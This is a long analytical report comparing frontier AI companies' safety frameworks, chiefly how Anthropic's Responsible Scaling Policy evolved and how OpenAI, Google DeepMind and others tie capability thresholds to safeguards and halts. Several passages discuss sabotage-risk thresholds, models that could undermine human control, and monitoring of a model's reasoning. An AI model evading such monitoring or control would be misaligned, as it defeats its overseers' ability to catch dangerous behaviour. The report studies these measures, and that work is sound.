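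The halt clause applied at every level, including those left blank. Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay new releases or both whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described this commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

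Anthropic tried to set the trigger early enough to stop before a model became dangerous. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which measures computing power after allowing for better training methods. It also aimed to design tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would have almost four times the triggering amount by the next, which is still below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5.

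If a test indicated that a model might be nearing the next level and that level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would resume only once Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already passed the threshold for the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights while executives considered deleting them. For a model already on sale, it would stop supplying new customers and add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing ones.

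The halt would be abrupt, but Anthropic planned to soften its effects. It promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause, during which its partners would keep access to the models they already had. That would work for a while, though customers would presumably leave once a rival had a much better model. Anthropic also said in advance that danger from other companies' language models would not excuse danger from its own.

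### Nine versions

Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Levels and triggers | Written response | Halt clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-1 to ASL-3; ASL-4 to follow | Lists of safeguards | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Capability thresholds for weapons and AI research; autonomy becomes a checkpoint | ASL-2 and ASL-3, now described mostly by the results they must achieve | No training or release without adequate safeguards |
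| 2.1, March 2025 | A second weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | ASL-3 safeguards at the lower thresholds; ASL-4, still unwritten, at the upper ones | Same |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Thresholds remain, but without future ASLs | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
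| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; revised threshold for new kinds of weapon | An outside trust can request external review of risk reports | Same, with a reminder that Anthropic may always choose to pause |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again | At least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports | Same |

Two of the changes before 2026 affected the size of the steps, and the first concerned autonomy. In 2023, a model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to self-replication would have required all the ASL-3 measures, with a pause if the security was not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update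 on its progress and start testing for the more serious AI research thresholds.

That is a much smaller step, and a sensible one. Anthropic said it no longer thought the abilities in question warranted ASL-3. It may well have been right, but a company that expected to meet an inconvenient trigger would have made the same change. Outsiders have trouble telling the two cases apart when the same company writes the trigger, runs the test and revises the rule.

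Anthropic made other parts of the policy more flexible after a candid review of its first year. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The new version of the policy allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. A three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rule.

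The second change came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which abandoned the promise to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic argued that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a fair point about AI, because a model can be close to a dangerous threshold in biology and far from one in AI research. A bank, by contrast, has one balance sheet, and losses push all its capital ratios in the same direction. A single level for the whole AI model would then require safeguards that it didn't need, whereas separate thresholds allow the safeguards to match each danger.

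The drawback was that Anthropic no longer had to define the next level before reaching the current one. Within two months it had activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, while ASL-4 was still mostly undefined. Anthropic kept a weaker promise to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it.

### How the detail ran out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last edition with a ladder of required levels. CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

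| Threshold | Ability | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with a basic science background to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 protection against both; details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully doing the job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 protection against theft, plus a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals |
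| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speeding up AI progress | At least ASL-4 protection against theft; probably a written case too |

The last trigger, AI R&D-5, meant two years of progress in one, measured against the pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that in that period the computing power used for leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of growth is therefore 35 × 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

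ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers, using measures such as visitor logs, staff training and security keys. ASL-3 security also had to stop organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary dishonest employees. It did not have to stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic, or the ten or so private groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees, a substantial share but one that most companies could spare while carrying on their main business. The policy contained little about ASL-4 security beyond the aim of stopping thieves with the resources of a state.

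The halt had also become more graduated. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could first use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a topic or switching to a weaker model for questions in one field. If temporary measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. For a model just under a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could require the next full test after less additional training than usual.

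These were probably the best-designed steps in any version, because several useful measures came before the drastic one. But they covered only missing ASL-3 safeguards. A reader could only guess that something similar would apply to missing ASL-4 safeguards, where temporary measures would be much harder to find.

### What replaced the higher levels

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite and gave three reasons for it. First, it had become hard to tell whether models had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth rather than AI safety. Third, some requirements at the higher levels would be very hard for one company to meet alone. Anthropic considered making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to satisfy, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

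Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separated what the company planned to do by itself from what it thought every developer should do. The table gives both in shortened wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
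| Standing in for scarce experts in the design of new weapons | Apply such protections to more uses; advise governments on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security around SL4 |
| AI with wide access to sensitive systems that could plausibly commit sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
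| AI that replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, better searches for ways round the safeguards, external review | Strong arguments covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and AI with dangerous goals, probably with security around SL4 |

Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for safeguards already in place. It says a list of controls for future models is "overly rigid", and it prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. This objection has some merit, since a list written in 2023 might have required the wrong defences in 2026, and a bank supervisor who relied only on capital ratios would have missed the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. But an outsider can check listed controls, such as whether a company blocks certain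 requests or keeps its records for 30 days, while the strength of an argument is a matter of opinion. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk management looks like.

Most of the specific requirements that remain are procedural. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. External reviewers must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. These duties are feasible and fairly easy to verify, but Anthropic could fulfill all of them and still release a dangerous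 model.

It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it completed another goal, an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. This goal was demanding because the system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such workarounds combined. However, Anthropic sets these goals itself, so it can choose ones it expects to meet.

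### Were the higher levels unaffordable?

Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Its main example is SL5, RAND's highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies. A RAND report described SL5 as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

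The example is less convincing because it describes stronger security than Anthropic's policy explicitly required. Version 2.2 required ASL-4 security to protect against states, but not explicitly against their best efforts. Even the industry recommendations in version 3.4, which Anthropic calls ambitious, are for security around SL4, one level below the example. SL4 might also be out of reach for a single company, or so disruptive that researchers could hardly work, but the RAND quotation doesn't establish either. Since Anthropic never finished writing ASL-4, nobody can say how burdensome it would have been.

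An expensive response can also affect whether a company admits that it has reached the trigger. Anthropic's record is consistent with this, although it doesn't prove motive. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, without being sure that its model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report, much as the threshold would have required, and such a report is inexpensive enough to produce when in doubt. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the requirements that could have been enormously expensive, before any model had officially triggered them.

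If Anthropic had kept those requirements, its evaluators would have faced the usual pressure when crossing a threshold has drastic consequences, which is to find that a model fell just short. Removing the requirement to halt therefore probably makes it easier to declare a threshold crossed, though the declaration has less effect.

### The argument from other developers

Anthropic also argues that a single company cannot control the overall danger. It says the world might end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while the rest continued, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

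The mackerel fleets have a similar problem, but when an AI company pauses, its rivals don't automatically take over the risk it stops creating. Suppose two developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from four points to two. The pause makes things worse only if the other developer's contribution more than doubles, perhaps because it gains customers and money or loses the benefit of the paused developer's safety research.

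That might happen, particularly if the pause lasted for years. But it is a much stronger claim than saying that the pausing company would bear the whole burden and the world would get only part of the hoped-for benefit. The weaker claim explains why no company wants to pause first, but Anthropic needs the stronger one to show that no company should, and that is hard to test.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the automated research threshold, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can match them. Neither commitment covers a close race with a competitor that cannot make the argument.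 Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He also asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on those commitments. A company that promises to stop may find it easier to recruit worried researchers or to persuade legislators that voluntary rules are enough. If it drops the promise when stopping becomes expensive, it keeps those advantages without doing what it promised.

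Some people had taken the promise literally. One critic, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, recalled that in almost every conversation about the RSP, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready.

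Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the changes, answered some of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky expected people to be upset about losing the sense that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but wrote that this had always been a misunderstanding. The company could revise the RSP at any time, and the text had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

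The second half of that reply fits version 2.2 better than version 1.0. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The exception in version 1.0, from 2023, was much narrower and did not extend to ordinary commercial competition. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have had to consult governments before using it.

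Karnofsky's argument about the power to revise is stronger. From the beginning, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so only the embarrassment of breaking its word held the company to it. US bank regulators, by contrast, can't repeal the 90-day deadline for a failing bank because it has become inconvenient. Without that sort of backing, Anthropic's promise was always likely to give way when it became very expensive to keep, and announcing the change before any model had reached the higher levels was more honest than quietly deciding that none ever would. Still, the risk of embarrassment mattered, and the RSP had some force while people believed in it. By Anthropic's own account, it pushed the company to develop better filters against misuse and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

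### The threshold without a halt

Anthropic soon reached the new policy's highest threshold, for automated research. It told investors this in a filing on 10 November 2026, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Under version 3.4, the company can meet the threshold by observing or expecting AI progress at twice the normal pace, if this is plausibly because AI is doing much of the research and further acceleration is likely. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

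It may have been late. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, had access to unpublished company data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but that they could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, close to the threshold of 2, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relied on METR's public report rather than the unpublished data and concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

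Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have required security against state-level thieves, and Anthropic could not have trained or released a model at that threshold without it. Under version 3.4, the response consists of the security projects, record-keeping and tests in the table, some of which Anthropic had already started or finished. The duty to obtain external review and the remaining promises to delay refer to a model that crosses the threshold, so a decision based mainly on future models may not trigger them. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

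Anthropic also acknowledges in version 3.4 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below this one, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. It had not added any by the time it announced that it had met the threshold.

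## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others specify at each level?

OpenAI's written policy still includes the kind of halt that Anthropic gave up in February 2026. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 policy, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level.

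Google DeepMind's policy has more levels and no instruction to halt. The main levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets an alert threshold before each CCL to warn staff that a model may reach that CCL before its next full assessment.

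The table shortens the wording of both policies. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a model is safe enough.

| Level | Trigger | Security and development | Release and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps people with basic training to create known threats | High-standard security | High-standard protection against misuse before external release |
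| OpenAI High, cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | High-standard security | The same, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security | No specific safeguard listed |
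| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical-standard safeguards and security | Sufficient safeguards, during development as well |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | The same halt | The same |
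| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | Fully automates AI research | The same halt | The same |
| Google alert threshold | Signs that a model may soon reach a CCL | Assess how close it is and draw up a response plan | Depends on the plan |
| Google TCL, CBRN | Creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Security that Google judges adequate | Safeguards and a risk review before external release |
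| Google TCL, stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Security that Google judges adequate | Periodic risk reviews, including of high-risk internal use |
| Google CCL, CBRN, cyber or manipulation | Adds expected harm on a severe scale | Security level 2+ | Safeguards, a safety case and a review before external release |
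| Google CCL, research acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 | The same, and also before high-risk internal use |
| Google CCL, research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4 | The same as for research acceleration |

To measure how much a model helps with weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with having no generative AI. Both baselines exclude modern AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. Both companies consider rival models later, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

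### Two thresholds where there were four

The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework had four levels, called Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored a model in each area of danger, added safeguards and scored it again. It could release the model only if the second score was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in April 2025, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is right in a narrow sense, since neither label required staff to do anything, and Medium mattered mainly as the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model. But a rise from Low to Medium gave outsiders an early sign of growing danger. Under version 2, a model is either at High or below it. OpenAI partly makes up for the loss of that early sign by promising to publish its test results for major releases and to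 start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

Dropping the second score probably matters more. In 2023 a model could drop from High to Medium once OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI now calls that method "flawed". Instead, it uses the best tools available to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, and judges the safeguards separately. This is a better measurement because a refusal that a clever user can get round doesn't remove the ability behind it. It also means a model at Critical stays at Critical, however good its safeguards become.

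OpenAI also changed which dangers it tracks. The harm must now be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. Google kept a level for manipulation but labelled it exploratory. A danger without a threshold has no escalation ladder, so a company can reduce its obligations by removing thresholds for some dangers, without weakening the remaining levels.

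### What a model at High needs

The security measures at High are the most specific part of OpenAI's policy. They include multi-factor authentication, encrypted data, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, staff on call around the clock to respond to break-ins, and regular checks by outside auditors. An auditor could check whether most of these exist. OpenAI bases them on ordinary corporate standards such as ISO 27001, and many large companies already take similar measures. But OpenAI doesn't specify which kinds of attackers the measures must stop, whereas Anthropic did for ASL-3 and the RAND levels do.

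OpenAI has more choice in how it protects against misuse. It has to address every plausible known route to severe harm by showing that users can't get the dangerous help from the model, that OpenAI would catch them before they did too much damage, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. For a model that is good at virology, this might mean training it to refuse dangerous requests, scanning conversations for suspicious ones, and giving full access only to researchers whose identity OpenAI has checked. OpenAI lists many such measures in long tables but warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

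These steps appear to disrupt OpenAI's business little, because it can keep training the model and selling it to nearly everyone. The framework also allows smaller steps within the High level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews each case, can recommend a narrower release instead of rejecting a release, and it aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

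OpenAI's requirements differ a good deal between areas. Cyber is the only area where a High rating triggers safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is security. That seems odd, since a model that does much of a company's research has plenty of chances to interfere with it. OpenAI covers part of this gap in its list of research subjects. It may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is rated High in any area and can also carry out long tasks on its own.

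In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use. His main complaint is that OpenAI gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a given set does. Austin's planners, by contrast, looked for triggers that gave at least a 95% chance of staying within the city's intensive care capacity.

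### Reading the halt clause

Read together, two rules in OpenAI's framework require it to stop development when a model reaches Critical, write a standard for the missing safeguards, meet that standard and then resume. The first rule, read literally, halts development only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards in writing. The second requires a model at Critical to have sufficient safeguards while it is still being developed.

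OpenAI doesn't say whether "further development" also covers other equally capable models, whether staff can keep using the model internally, or whether safety research on it can continue. Anthropic's version 2.2 was more precise on the first point, extending the pause to any model at least as capable as the one with inadequate security. OpenAI also sets no deadline for writing the standard.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no models at Critical and expected to update the framework before it had one. The halt was therefore a default in place of a standard that nobody had written yet. If OpenAI finished the standard in time, a model that reached Critical would move to stricter safeguards, perhaps without interruption. If it didn't, the company would have to stop its main activity.

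That gives OpenAI a good reason to prepare early. It also means that the size of the jump is a poor measure of the size of the danger. US law requires regulators to close a bank at 2% capital because owners with almost nothing left to lose tend to gamble. OpenAI halts at Critical because it doesn't yet know what else to do. That is a respectable reason, but OpenAI can remove it by writing a weak standard.

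The boundary between High and Critical depends on some vague words. To reach Critical for cyber, a model must be able to break into "many" hardened critical systems without human help. Suppose testers try a model on ten such systems, and it breaks into four. If they decide that four isn't many, the model stays at High and OpenAI can release it with safeguards. Otherwise, development stops. OpenAI decides such cases by "holistic judgment" rather than by formula, and test scores are only one part of that judgment.

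OpenAI sets two alternative triggers for the Critical level in self-improvement. A model meets the first if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. This trigger would come late, because if "several months" means 13 weeks, the company would have made 65 weeks' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting it. The second trigger, a research agent better than any human scientist, could come sooner but is much harder to measure.

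The halt isn't automatic either. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. So the people who would bear the commercial loss from a halt also decide, at least at first, whether a model has reached the level that requires one.

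OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. That is easy if the other developer has few safeguards, so the judgement about overall risk is the main limit on how far OpenAI can lower its own.

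### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

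The new document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. In the first two areas, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and Tier 1 restores something like the old lower levels. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The second document sets a different response, though. OpenAI may approve a model for further development and internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and this rule isn't tied to a particular tier. A model that can attack hardened systems unaided could therefore face a halt under the first policy and a risk assessment under the second. California requires large developers to follow the frontier framework they publish, and OpenAI has named the second document as its framework, so the state may have little power to enforce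 the halt in the first.

On 18 August 2026, after preliminary signs that a model called Astra might be at the Critical level for cyber, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still applied the thresholds from version 2 of the framework.

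OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", so a rule of this kind may come next. It would put a small, frequent check on every large run, whereas the halt clause applies only at the top of the ladder. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version of the framework.

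### A review at every level

Google first runs tests for early signs of danger. It does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, Google may instead change the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google changed the threshold for that reason or for convenience.

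At a TCL or CCL, staff add safeguards, try to break them and estimate the remaining risk. If it is too high, they improve the safeguards and repeat the process. An internal body, which Google identifies only as "the appropriate governance function", then decides whether the release can go ahead. At a CCL, staff must also write a safety case.

The difference between a TCL and a CCL is small, which makes this the most gradual part of any framework discussed here. When a model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, Google periodically reviews the risk that the model will act against its developers' intentions. If the risk from internal use is too high, staff add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The company can continue its research throughout.

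But Google leaves most of the response open. It may choose the specific mitigations only when a model reaches the level, because it can't always predict what will suit models beyond the current frontier. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its lists. An outsider with access to Google's records could check that a safety case exists, but couldn't tell from the policy what it should contain.

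Google is more specific about security. Level 2+ uses RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, teams that look for insider threats and searches for signs of tampering in training data. Levels 3 and 4 add stricter access controls, and level 4 also adds measures to isolate the model's weights. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of concrete measures, which would have been easier to check.

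Google is unusually open about weighing security against innovation. It recommends only security level 2+ for a model that greatly helps cyberattackers, although it accepts that powerful states might want to steal such a model. It chose this level because stronger security would bring "costs to innovation" and because it expects automated defences to reduce the harm. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends level 4 despite the effect on innovation, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

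These levels are also recommendations, and Google can accept a lower one. Its security may count as adequate if it matches what other developers use for similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI's comparable exception requires a public announcement and safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google requires neither, so two companies with the same weak security could each cite the other's to justify their own.

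Google's rules have no halt clause, but they might still require it to stop developing a model. Under those rules, developing a model further once it reaches a Critical Capability Level is an acceptable risk only if the model's security is adequate. If it weren't, Google would logically have to pause. Google never says this, though, and since it decides what counts as adequate, it would probably find another solution first. The other safeguards apply to external release and, for research and misalignment risks, to high-risk internal use, but not to further development.

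The two companies differ most at the top of the cyber ladder. OpenAI's policy would rate a model that can break into many hardened systems unaided as Critical, and development would halt if the safeguard standard for that level wasn't ready. Google's policy would place the same model at "cyber uplift level 1", its only cyber level, which a much weaker model could also reach. Google recommends the same security for the weaker model as for the stronger one. Its reviewers might demand stronger safeguards for the more dangerous model, but the ladder doesn't require them to.

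### Frameworks with other shapes

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the response depended on the risk that remained after mitigation. At High, Meta would not release a model until it had reduced the risk to Moderate. At Critical, where a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the planned release, it would stop development. Because this halt comes only after milder measures have failed, staff who want to continue have a reason to be optimistic about the mitigations.

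In its framework from the same month, Microsoft rated capabilities from low to critical and promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Amazon set a single critical threshold for each area of danger, above which it would not deploy a model without appropriate safeguards. Crossing a single threshold need not change the requirements much if the safeguards are easy to add, and Amazon could keep developing the model while it worked on them.

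In August 2025 xAI took the unusual step of setting numerical thresholds. One condition for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. In a test of 1,000 requests, a model that answered 49 would pass and one that answered 50 would fail. Anyone with the same requests could check the result, which is an advantage over a standard such as "sufficiently minimize". But the result only measures how well the safeguards work on those requests, and a determined attacker might need only one of the 49 answers.

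In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a framework with two lines. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks a danger that society shouldn't tolerate. Below the yellow line, developers can deploy a model with routine monitoring. Between the lines they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and beyond the red line they should suspend development, deployment or both. The middle zone adds a step between routine deployment and suspension, but its effect depends largely on how far apart the lines are.

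The EU's code of practice, also from July 2025, lets companies design their own ladders. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one their model hasn't reached, and describe in general terms the mitigations each tier would need. They can proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Requiring a tier the model hasn't reached addresses a weakness in Anthropic's later policy, which dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. But the description of mitigations can be general, so a company can comply without writing a response that outsiders could check.

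### Which texts contain a cliff

The clearest abrupt jumps in response are at OpenAI's Critical level and the Shanghai framework's red line, where a finding about the model can lead directly to a halt. Meta and Microsoft also wrote halts into their 2025 frameworks, but these depend on a failure to mitigate the risk. In Google's and Amazon's frameworks and OpenAI's legal framework, the strongest response depends on a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

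Staff usually have less reason to avoid finding that a model has reached a threshold when the response is left open than when it is drastic and fixed in advance. At Google, reaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL) triggers only more work and a review. An OpenAI evaluator who doesn't want to report a model at Critical can use the vagueness of "many" in the definition to avoid doing so.

Google's approach has the disadvantage that outsiders would find it harder to identify a breach. If Google declared that a model had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and carried on, they would need to see the safety case and know how much risk Google considers acceptable before calling that a breach. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, because anyone can see that the company has broken it if it declares a model to be at Critical and carries on without a standard.

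## What did the lower AI levels cost when models reached them?

Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to several models, usually without being sure that the model had reached the level that required them. They still released each model. The consequences ranged from writing one extra report to blocking almost all biology questions for two months.

### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

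Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic put under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached CBRN-3, the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, but could no longer rule it out. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

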